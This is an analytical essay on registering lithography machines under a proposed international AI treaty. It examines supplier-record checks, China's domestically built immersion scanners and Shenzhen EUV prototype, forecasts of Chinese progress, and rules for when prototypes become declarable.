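# Registering domestically built lithography scanners and non-optical patterning tools under an AI treaty

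## What a lithography registry would record, and where supplier records run out

A lithography registry would list the machines that print patterns on advanced computer chips, as part of an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Each member state would declare which machines it has, where they are and what they can do, and inspectors would check the declaration. No treaty of this kind is in force, but researchers have published proposals containing parts of the idea since 2023. The reasoning is that the largest AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few kinds of machine can pattern finely enough.

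For most lithography machines, an inspector could check the registry against the seller's own records. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, knows what it shipped and to whom. But some states are building their own lithography machines, which have no outside seller whose records an inspector could check.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. A fab (chip factory) makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. A lithography machine then shines light onto a mask, a plate with that layer's master pattern, and the machine's optics project a smaller image of the pattern onto the resist. The light changes the resist chemically, a developer washes part of it away, and other machines etch or fill the uncovered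 areas. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. An advanced chip goes through this process dozens of times.

Scanners do this for advanced chips. A scanner exposes the wafer one small field at a time, sweeping a narrow strip of light across the mask while the mask and wafer move in step. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, other things being equal. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 248 or 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV scanners keep a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which lets 193-nanometre light form a finer image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so EUV scanners work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

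A fab without EUV can still make very fine layers by multipatterning, which splits one dense pattern into two or more sparse ones and prints them in turn, each in the gaps of the last. Every extra pass takes time and can add defects that ruin the chip. The passes also have to line up. Overlay is the error, in nanometres, in how one layer lines up with another, and a scanner with poor overlay can't do much multipatterning, however sharp its lens is. Throughput is the number of wafers the machine exposes per hour.

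Together, these quantities limit how much a fab can make. For illustration, suppose a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day, or 4,000 exposures a day. The scanner can support 100 finished wafers a day if each needs 40 exposures on it, or about 67 if multipatterning raises that number to 60.

Older machines therefore matter to a treaty too. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) find that export controls have kept EUV machines out of China. But they expect the Chinese company Huawei to print huge quantities of advanced AI chips unless the United States and its allies restrict China's ability to buy and upgrade older scanners. A registry confined to EUV would leave out those scanners.

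### What the AI-agreement proposals ask for

Treaty designers look at chipmaking because few firms supply it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count one maker of EUV machines, three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, that fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Another reason is that a production line can turn out new AI chips for many years, whereas each chip is useful for only a few. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry that a state could join a treaty, build up a chip industry as a member in good standing, and then withdraw.

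Proposals for AI agreements give less attention to chipmaking tools than to chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven would register where AI chips are, three would inspect fabs, and two would control exports of fab equipment. Their comparison has no category for a register of the tools themselves, although they add that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls on fabs if dangerous AI came to need less computing power. Two shorter works single out equipment. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on EUV machines alongside fab inspections and verified shutdowns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts EUV systems, and the optics and lasers inside lithography machines, in its top tier of controlled goods, with tags on physical parts and penalties for inventories that do not match.

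An appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the nearest thing to a registry. Baker imagines a treaty under which states notify an international body of the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of advanced AI chips "and of the machines that make them". The appendix then considers three ways a state could produce chips in secret. It might declare its machines honestly but under-report their output, which instruments on the machines could reveal. It might hide extra machines inside a declared fab, so Baker would have inspectors search the building, check its layout for secret rooms and monitor what passes through the gates. Or it might build an entire undeclared fab, which Baker would try to detect through satellites and other intelligence, challenge inspections (visits at short notice to a suspect site)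 and monitoring of sales by companies that supply fabs. Baker says explicitly that this is not a policy suggestion. The appendix is meant to show that methods with a nuclear precedent could verify such a treaty.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats lithography machines mainly as evidence about the fab that houses them. An inspector who finds EUV scanners knows roughly what class of chip the fab can make. Finding none doesn't rule out advanced chips, since a fab may still reach fine features by multipatterning. The number of lithography machines puts an upper bound on how many chips the fab can make, by the arithmetic above. The paper also lists ways a state could cheat, including concealing manufacturing capability from inspectors and making its chips at home to escape the analysis of customs data.

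Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a "supply chain registry" that would list production facilities but not the tools in them. They also propose that intelligence agencies and an international body track major inputs, from raw materials to EUV machines. They rate this tracking as of medium feasibility, taking one to three years to design and put in place, and fab inspections, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. Both ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also warn that tracking the supply chain works only as long as no alternative way of producing chips becomes viable. A successful domestically built scanner would be a step toward such an alternative.

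The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the only one of these texts written as treaty articles. Its definition of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" names lithography first. Article VI, on chip production, would have a Coalition Technical Body coordinate the monitoring of fabs and "key inputs to chip production", so that "unmonitored supply chains are not established". Where monitoring is not feasible, "production of AI chips will be halted". Under the same article, "No Party sells or transfers AI chips or AI chip manufacturing equipment" unless the technical body authorises and tracks the transaction. Equipment transfers between or within member countries would need the consensus of an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Transfers to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

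Two features of the draft leave room for a home-built tool. The controls bite on a sale or transfer. A scanner that moves from a domestic toolmaker to a domestic fab probably counts as a transfer within a member state, but outsiders would learn of it only if that state reported it. And the definition turns on use, since it covers equipment that makes AI chips, while the same article leaves members free to trade equipment for other advanced chips among themselves. One immersion scanner can pattern a phone processor in the morning and an AI chip in the afternoon. Fedasiuk and Torres object to the same weakness in export controls, and want rules that sort tools by what they can produce and not by what buyers declare. A registry would need to do likewise. (Another article of the draft restricts research into better chip fabrication, which might catch the development of a new scanner before anyone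 had one to declare.)

Governments are not close to agreeing to any of this. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. Such talks do not oblige either side to declare chips, let alone scanners. A week after Bessent's statement, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) was still arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Scher and colleagues concede that the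 political will for their proposed agreement does not exist.

### A registry entry and the seller's copy of it

None of these proposals gives a form for declaring a lithography tool, so its contents are a matter of inference. Baker's list supplies most of the fields. The draft agreement supplies a model in its register of AI chips, which asks for location, type, quantity and serial numbers within 120 days of entry into force and an update at least every 90 days. For a scanner, the entry and the records that could confirm it might look like this:

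| Field | What the state would declare | What a seller such as ASML could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The company or institute that assembled the tool | Order and export-licence files |
| Model | Type and installed options | Factory build record, later upgrade orders |
| Serial number | The number on the frame, and on the main modules | Build and shipment records |
| Site | Fab, building and position on the floor | Delivery address, installation report, latest service visit |
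| Capability | Wavelength, finest line in one exposure, overlay, throughput | Acceptance tests, service data, upgrade history |

The first three fields hardly change over a machine's life, so a shipment record from years ago would still be accurate for them. Records of site and capability go out of date, because after the last service visit a fab can move a scanner, sell it, or strip it for parts, and someone other than the maker may improve its overlay. The capability field also has to suit tools that are not scanners. A nanoimprint machine presses its pattern into the resist and has no wavelength to declare, so if the form required one, the machine would be only partly described or left out of the registry.

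ASML would have extensive records on its machines in China. It drew 27 percent of its 2025 revenue from there, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and it still services immersion scanners in Chinese fabs. Fedasiuk and Torres want to restrict that servicing as an export control. This would deprive a later registry of information, because ASML uses service visits to confirm that a machine is still in place and still runs as it did. A treaty would also have to secure access to ASML's records, which contain customers' trade secrets and are held by a company subject to Dutch law.

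With access to supplier records, inspectors could check for undeclared scanners as well as verify individual entries. If ASML's records showed 120 immersion scanners delivered to a country that declared 117, inspectors would know that three were missing from the declaration, and they would have the serial numbers and last known addresses to start from.

### When the state is also the supplier

A scanner that a state builds for its own fabs, as firms in Shanghai are doing, will also have build records and acceptance tests, since a factory can hardly work without them. But the declaring state, or a firm it controls, produces and holds every document in the right-hand column of the table, so those files give an inspector no independent check on the declaration. Serial numbers lose most of their value because the maker can skip or reuse them. Customs records don't help with a finished machine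 that never crosses a border, and Baker's monitoring of fab suppliers doesn't help if the supplier is part of the concealment.

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration, meaning that what it declared is true, and its completeness, meaning that it declared everything it should have. An inspector can at least partly test the correctness of an entry for a home-built scanner by going to see whether the machine is there and matches the entry. Completeness is harder to test. Baker suggests that inspectors check random samples of declared items, which is an efficient way to catch false entries but cannot find a machine that the state left off the list. In the example of the 117 scanners, ASML's total exposed the gap, but nobody outside the state has a total for home-built machines.

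The difficulty is worst for the baseline, the first verified inventory, against which inspectors measure every later change. If the baseline omits a machine, moving that machine won't register as a change, and each later inspection can confirm the list without helping inspectors find the missing machine.

Nuclear safeguards ran into this problem. Under the standard agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from those facilities. But the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In three of them, the agency began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies.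 Largely to close this gap, states later negotiated Additional Protocols that give inspectors wider access.

The gap may matter less for chips if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that a covert fab cannot at present make frontier AI chips, because the plant would be too large and complex to build in secret. A hidden scanner would then have to join a declared production line to be of much use. Inspectors with access to that fab's floor would have a fair chance of seeing it, since a modern scanner weighs many tonnes and needs a clean room. The argument is weaker for scanners not yet in use. A finished scanner could be kept in a warehouse, at the factory that built it or in a research institute until its owner left the treaty, and inspections of declared fabs would not find it.

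## The immersion scanners built in Shanghai

A state-owned company in Shanghai has reportedly begun to produce immersion DUV scanners for Chinese chipmakers. If an AI treaty took effect soon, these would probably be the most capable scanners that no outside supplier had records of. Almost everything publicly known about them comes from unnamed sources. Some of the company's engineers came from an older Shanghai firm. That firm has been announcing scanners for two decades, and its history is a useful guide to how far such news can be trusted.

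### What SMEE sold and what it only announced

The older firm is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group best known for forecasting AI, traces SMEE's history. The firm's first major project, under a state research scheme called the 863 Program, was to build a dry scanner (one without the film of water) using 193-nanometre light. SMEE fell well short, and the government launched a second effort in 2008.

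The only tools SMEE has sold steadily are i-line machines, which use 365-nanometre light and print coarser patterns than DUV tools do. Customers seem to have used SMEE's machines mostly for packaging, the stage in which a finished chip gets its casing and outside connections. SMEE's krypton fluoride (KrF) scanner, which uses 248-nanometre laser light, brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before the company dropped it for lack of interest.

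SMEE had less success with finer patterns. Chipmakers label each generation of their processes in nanometres, such as 90, 28 or 7. Smaller numbers mean denser chips, though the labels no longer measure any particular feature. In 2011 SMEE built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry 193-nanometre scanner for the 90 nm generation, and the AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales of it since. Yet SMEE said in May 2025 that its 90 nm scanner had entered mass production, according to TrendForce's *China’s SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported in July 2026 that the SSA600 had never reached sustained sales (*Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*), but in August it reported that the scanner was in mass production (*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

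A delivered scanner may not work. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive at a Chinese toolmaker recalls seeing an SMEE scanner that still did not work properly after a year at a customer's plant. A registry would need a rule for machines that have a maker, a serial number and a site but cannot print usable patterns.

There is even less evidence for the SSA800, an immersion scanner meant for the 28 nm generation. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, but the post was soon gone. Tom's Hardware, in its August overview, attributes the deleted claim to state media. The AI Futures Project accepts that SMEE may have some prototypes, but it knows about the machine mostly from statements and industry rumour.

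The rumour returned two years later, when China's Ministry of Science and Technology announced a contract of about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for an SMEE scanner with the model number SSC800/10. Because of the 800, some people took it for the missing 28 nm machine. The trade site ICsmart found that it was a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nanometres, TrendForce reported. Another site put its overlay at 15 nanometres, compared with 2.5 for ASML's best immersion scanners. The procurement notice gave the maker, model number and price, and outsiders could work out the rest. A Chinese government guideline gave more detail about another machine, a 193-nanometre scanner with a resolution of 65 nanometres and an overlay below 8, according to Wccftech's *China Might Be 15 Years Behind US, ASML In Chipmaking*. So Chinese authorities have already published, for a less advanced scanner, most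 of the information that would go in a registry's capability field.

In 2025 SMEE moved its packaging business into a new firm, AMIES, and kept the development of front-end scanners, which pattern the chip itself. In November 2026 SMEE showed transparent models of two of these scanners, the KrF SSC800 and the i-line SSB800, at a trade fair in Shanghai. According to the 21st Century Business Herald's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), SMEE says that more than 90 percent of their key components are domestic, and that machines in service at leading Chinese logic and memory plants have processed over ten million wafers with uptime above 92 percent.

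Both scanners are dry, so the 90 percent figure does not apply to immersion machines. A small fleet could have processed the ten million wafers. At the 4,000 exposures a day used as an illustration earlier, one scanner would reach ten million in about seven years, and seven scanners would take about a year. This assumes SMEE counts a wafer each time it passes through a machine, which the company does not specify.

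### From Yuliangsheng's prototype to Aishengna's production

The immersion scanner now in the news came from a younger company, Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology. The AI Futures Project dates its founding to 2022, but could not open the Chinese web page behind that date from outside China and asked readers to verify it. Yuliangsheng's parent is SiCarrier, a toolmaker in Shenzhen that grew out of the telecoms company Huawei in 2021. According to Nikkei Asia, Yuliangsheng was receiving staff and technical help from SMEE by 2025.

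In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng. The machine was meant for 28 nm chips, with mass production to follow as early as 2027. The newspaper compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. Tom's Hardware writes that Yuliangsheng had delivered three machines to fabs for testing by the end of 2025, but that nobody has officially confirmed the deliveries.

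On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, citing two unnamed people, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners. It did not name the company. A day later, Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters and citing one unnamed source, identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first were to go to SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Potkin's source added that the scanner still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's.

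Corporate records support parts of this account. They show that Aishengna was established in August 2023, has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital, and belongs to two state-owned shareholders, one of them Shanghai Electric Holding. Corporate and recruitment records also list it at the same Shanghai address as Yuliangsheng. The company has no website. Aishengna, its shareholders and the three chipmakers did not respond to Reuters.

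Five machines a year is a small output compared with the roughly 130 immersion scanners ASML expects to ship in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, many critical components of the Chinese scanner still come from Japan, and late deliveries of those parts have held this year's output to about five.

### What the reports would put on the form

An inspector filling in registry entries for these scanners from published reports alone would have trouble even with the number of machines. Potkin called it mass production and expected deliveries later in the year. Two days later, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reported that Aishengna's first five machines had already been delivered. Li (2026), *China's DUV shock*, published in DIGITIMES the same day, described Aishengna as "reportedly coordinating limited production". The trade site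 All About Industries gives five machines in its text and six in a picture caption, which names Yuliangsheng as the company delivering them.

More than three months later, on November 5, the Chinese financial site 中财网 still expected about five machines to reach the same three chipmakers in 2026 (*国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代*, 2026). No delivery has been publicly confirmed since the summer, so the July report of five delivered machines looks premature, though the machines could have been delivered without an announcement.

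It is also unclear whether the five or six machines include the three that Yuliangsheng reportedly sent out for testing in 2025. Even if the whole plan for 2026 succeeds, then, the total at the end of the year could be anything from five to nine. The other fields fare no better:

| Field | What the reports would support | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Aishengna, from one unnamed source | All About Industries credits Yuliangsheng with the development |
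| Model | No published name; similar to ASML's NXT:1950i | "Mount Everest" is this scanner's code name in Tom's Hardware, but an EUV project in the AI Futures Project's account |
| Serial number | Nothing | Everything |
| Site | Three chipmakers as customers | Which fab, which building, and whether the machines have arrived |
| Capability | 28 nm generation in one exposure, 7 nm with multipatterning | Any figure for overlay or throughput |

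Some of the confusion comes from ordinary press errors. The summary attached to Griessel (2026), *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing*, calls Aishengna the only manufacturer able to make EUV machines, but that description fits ASML.

The companies are hard to tell apart, which adds to the uncertainty about the maker. Aishengna has people from two other firms, shares an address with one of them and has a Shanghai Electric company as a shareholder, while SMEE is affiliated with the Shanghai Electric group. In South Korea, *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) reports an industry view that China is gathering researchers from sanctioned companies into a new one to cope with American restrictions. Whatever the motive, a state that can move a scanner team into a new company within three years can do so again under a treaty. A registry that tracked toolmakers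 by name could then lose track of the team. It would be safer to register the buildings where scanners are assembled, whoever the tenant is, and to ask each new company which earlier machines its staff had built.

Press reports could still give inspectors questions to ask. If China declared eight domestically built immersion scanners, all at SMIC, an inspector could ask what had happened to the machines intended for Hua Hong and CXMT. The answer might well be innocent, since plans change. But the reports are too weak to prove that a declaration is false or complete.

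### How soon the scanners could matter

How many scanners a registry would have to cover, and how much they could add to China's output of advanced chips, depends on how fast the programme grows. China currently makes its most advanced chips at 7 nm, on imported machines. The AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese scanners able to make 7 nm chips will be in large-scale commercial use. It took the time ASML and the wider industry needed to reach that stage from an earlier point, and added it to the date when China reached a comparable point.

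| Starting point abroad | End point | Interval | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DUV research tool, 1988 | TSMC makes 7 nm chips, 2018 | 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| ASML's first KrF tool, 1991 | TSMC makes 7 nm chips, 2018 | 27 years | SMEE's first KrF tool, 2011 | 2038 |
| ASML's machines of 2007 | ASML's 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di, 2015 | 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
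| ASML's machines of 2007 | TSMC makes 7 nm chips, 2018 | 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

The results cluster around 2035 but depend heavily on the starting point chosen. If China's effort began with the 2008 relaunch, an alternative the forecast mentions, the first row gives 2038 instead of 2032. All four rows also depend on the history of a single successful company.

The AI Futures Project treats these dates as starting points to adjust. China could be faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, can hire ASML's former staff and take its machines apart, and has a government willing to pay. More capable AI could also speed up the research, though the forecast doesn't say by how much. But China could be slower because its parts makers have less experience than ASML's had. Toolmakers also learn from customers who use their machines heavily, and Chinese fabs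 have mostly avoided domestic scanners when they could get ASML's.

Other estimates are shorter. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank UBS expect China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031. They judged the technology's maturity from Chinese patents, especially those on light sources and lasers. They place China roughly where ASML was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. Didier Scemama of Bank of America told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that progress could take five, ten or fifteen years.

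UBS puts China at ASML's 2004 level, further behind than the AI Futures Project's estimate of 2007, yet it expects results sooner. Under the AI Futures method, starting from the 2004 level in 2026 would lead to 7 nm production between 2037 and 2040, though the comparison is rough because UBS chose 2004 partly by counting back from ASML's EUV machines. Most of the gap between the forecasts probably arises because UBS is forecasting when scanners will be made in quantity, while the AI Futures Project is forecasting when those scanners will be used to make 7 nm chips in quantity. Both could be right if Chinese factories in 2030 were producing dozens of immersion scanners a year that made 28 nm chips well and 7 nm chips badly.

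The day after the story broke, JP Morgan's analysts similarly distinguished a handful of tools from tools fit for high-volume manufacturing. In a note quoted by The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), they wrote that "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs" are what matter in high-volume manufacturing. None of those four figures is public for the Shanghai scanners.

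Some coverage treated the July reports as refuting the longer forecasts. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, contrasted the news with the AI Futures Project's month-old estimate and remarked that "the timing is what stings". But it described the forecast as covering commercial-scale immersion scanners in general and left out the 7 nm condition. The forecast had also already accounted for Yuliangsheng's prototype, the tests at SMIC and the plan for mass production in 2027. The AI Futures Project expected the 2027 machine to resemble the NXT:1950i, which it says ASML first shipped in 2009.

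If the machines of 2026 are already at that level, the last two rows of the table can be recalculated from 2026. ASML took six years to get from the NXT:1950i to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC's 7 nm chips came nine years after the NXT:1950i. Adding those intervals to 2026 gives 2032 and 2035, each a year earlier than before. Taken at face value, the July news therefore justifies shortening the forecast slightly. Wafers from an Aishengna scanner in regular production, with a known yield, would justify shortening it much more.

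All these forecasts use a commercial standard, but a government that wanted AI chips badly enough might accept scanners that fall short of it. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and CXMT had kept using various kinds of domestic equipment even after faults in it had ruined a significant share of their chips. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment domestically, which should give Aishengna customers even for a mediocre scanner. There is therefore reason to register these machines under a treaty years before they are commercially competitive. Registering them early would also be easier, because if the reported plan holds, there will be between 25 and 29 of them at the end of 2027, few enough for inspectors to visit every one that China declares.

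## The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

As far as outsiders know, China's EUV effort has so far produced one secret machine in a laboratory, whereas the Shanghai scanners have named customers and a production plan. The fullest account is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

According to them, a team of former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. ASML's most advanced EUV scanners are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons. The team failed to match that size, then made its machine many times larger to get more power. It now fills nearly an entire factory floor. By December 2025 the prototype was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people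 close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

An ASML scanner makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into a plasma that gives off the light, and mirrors direct it to the mask and then to the wafer. The mirrors are the hardest part to copy. If a mirror were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. An optics institute in Changchun made the prototype operational by feeding EUV light into its optical system, but Reuters' sources said the optics still needed a lot of work.

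The project hid the identities of its staff. One recruit from ASML received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he met former colleagues who were also using aliases. Staff could not tell outsiders what they were building, or even that they worked there. Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved, keeps its teams apart so that none of them knows what the others are doing.

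The builders could not buy an EUV system from ASML, so they salvaged parts from its older machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on the secondhand market, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the real buyer. They also used export-restricted components from the Japanese toolmakers Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of DUV and EUV machines, while a camera films each desk.

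China has not confirmed any of this. The *Global Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked the story for its unnamed sources, but Asia Times noted that it did not deny the laboratory's existence. In March 2025, Chinese media had reported that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen. That may be an inaccurate report of the same machine, or there may be a second machine.

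### The year since, and the forecasts

No public report up to early December 2026 describes a wafer printed in Shenzhen. In July, Potkin wrote that the prototype was still years from production. In August, Tom's Hardware wrote that the prototype had not yet exposed a wafer. But the article attributed this to the Reuters investigation, which reported only that the machine had produced no working chips, and a machine can print test patterns for years before it produces one.

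In October a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, but there is still no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source that it claims is 90 percent domestic, according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026). ASML's production sources give about 600 watts, so each exposure with the prototype would take about forty times as long, other things being equal. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reportedly reached about 100 watts by a different method, which some analysts think will be hard to scale up. The kind of source the Shenzhen machine uses is not publicly known.

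*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two South Korean professors who suspect other motives behind such announcements. Ahn Jin-ho thinks they may be meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Nobody has publicised the Shenzhen machine despite these motives, so the lack of news about a first wafer is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

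The AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese EUV machines will be in large-scale commercial use making 5 nm chips. As with DUV, it took a Chinese starting date and added the time the same step took abroad. It used two methods, one based on the history of the whole industry and the other on ASML's products.

| Method | Interval abroad | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Founding of an American EUV consortium, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm chips, 2020: 23 years | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
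| Industry | The same 23 years | Serious development begins, 2021 | 2044 |
| Product | ASML demonstration tool of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm chips: 12 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| Product | ASML demonstration tool of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm chips: 14 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The product method may overstate how advanced the Shenzhen prototype is. ASML had a working prototype in-house in 2001 and began installing machines at research partners in 2006, according to heise online. The Shenzhen machine makes light but has never left its laboratory, so it looks more like the 2001 prototype. Adding the 19 years between 2001 and 2020 to 2025 gives 2044, the same as the latest date in the table.

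There are also reasons to expect it sooner, including those given earlier for DUV. For example, China can skip xenon, which ASML tried in its light source before settling on tin. Chinese hackers have also broken into ASML several times. Demand is stronger too. ASML's first EUV customers mostly made smartphone chips and bought tens of machines a year, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks China could want more than 100 a year for AI chips.

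AI could help with the research. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. The dates in the table are based on how fast people worked between 1997 and 2020, so they are probably too late if AI speeds up engineering a lot. But AI helps less with polishing the mirrors and running wafers through a fab to find out what goes wrong.

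Other obstacles could cause delay. Chinese firms have barely begun research on resists for EUV light, and export controls on other chipmaking tools could leave a Chinese fab unable to test an EUV scanner properly. ASML needed well over a decade of expensive development to make its EUV machines ready for commercial use, and it succeeded only because Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in the company. A state can fund development for longer than a company can, but it can't buy the experience those chipmakers contributed.

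The 2028 and 2030 targets are compatible with these forecasts because they are for working chips from a prototype, not commercial production. A registry would have to deal with the machine long before 2037.

### An entry for a machine with no maker

The first entry on the registry form sketched earlier is the maker. The Chinese government runs the Shenzhen project, Huawei coordinates it, and research institutes supply major parts. Tom's Hardware reports that SMEE handles system integration. The AI Futures Project could not work out how the project relates to Yuliangsheng and its parent. For a machine like this, a registry could record which organisation controls the building and make it responsible for the entry.

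A one-off machine may have no serial number either. Inspectors can do without one while there is only one machine, but they would need a lasting identifier once the builders made a second, or took the first apart and reused it. An identifier on the frame would be of limited use, because engineers keep rebuilding a prototype. If they replace the light source one year and the mirrors the next, an inspector who returns after three years may find little of the machine that the baseline described. The entry would also need a running log of the main modules and when each one changed.

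The salvaged parts also complicate the registration of other machines. Suppose a fab sends the wafer stage, the table that carries the wafer during exposure, from a registered immersion scanner to the Shenzhen laboratory. The scanner is still in place with the right number on its frame, but it can't print. If the state keeps declaring it as working, the registry will count the machines correctly but overstate their capability. If the state declares it scrapped, inspectors would want to know where the useful parts went. They would have to account for parts as well as whole machines.

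Salvaged parts can also help inspectors, because a module from an ASML scanner may carry a number that ASML can trace to the original machine and its first buyer. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Shanghai immersion scanner uses Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML, so those lenses might be traceable in the same way. But supplier records often stop at the first sale. Reuters found older ASML equipment in Chinese online auctions as recently as October 2025, and intermediaries can then resell it several more times. Tracing will also get harder as Chinese parts replace foreign ones, which is a reason to take the baseline early.

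Interviews with staff would be less useful than usual, because an engineer who works under a false name and knows only one module can describe that module but can't tell an inspector how many complete machines exist.

### When a prototype should become declarable

None of the AI-agreement proposals discussed earlier specifies when an experimental machine must be declared. ASML would have declared its first EUV machine in 2001 under a rule based on a working prototype, in 2006 under a rule based on delivery to a research partner, and around 2018 under a rule based on commercial use.

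The earliest point at which a state could be required to declare a machine is first light, when the machine first generates EUV light. Declaring then would let inspectors see the machine while its builders were still testing it and before they had made copies. But a rule based on light alone would cover a lot of equipment that can't make chips. Laboratories use EUV sources to inspect masks and test resists. Esol, a South Korean company, develops EUV sources for inspection systems, and Langdao Silex has shown a source without a scanner. States would also resist opening their laboratories so early, since inspectors might pass on what they learned.

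A first printed wafer is better evidence that the machine is a lithography tool, but it is hard to decide what counts as a printed wafer. Ahn told Jo that one could truthfully say Esol had printed a pattern with its EUV source, and that this would mean little for commercial chip production. If the rule required a working chip instead, the builders could print test patterns for years without declaring anything. Under either rule, the event happens in private, at a time the state chooses.

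Requiring registration when a scanner is delivered to a fab is the least intrusive rule and the easiest to check, because trucks have to move many tonnes of equipment into a building that inspectors already visit. It also fits the AI Futures Project's view that large-scale manufacturing matters more than producing functional light or a few working chips. But it would miss finished scanners that a state keeps in storage. It could also miss the Shenzhen prototype, which fills a factory floor. A machine that size is unlikely to be delivered anywhere, so if it ever makes chips, it may well make them where it is now.

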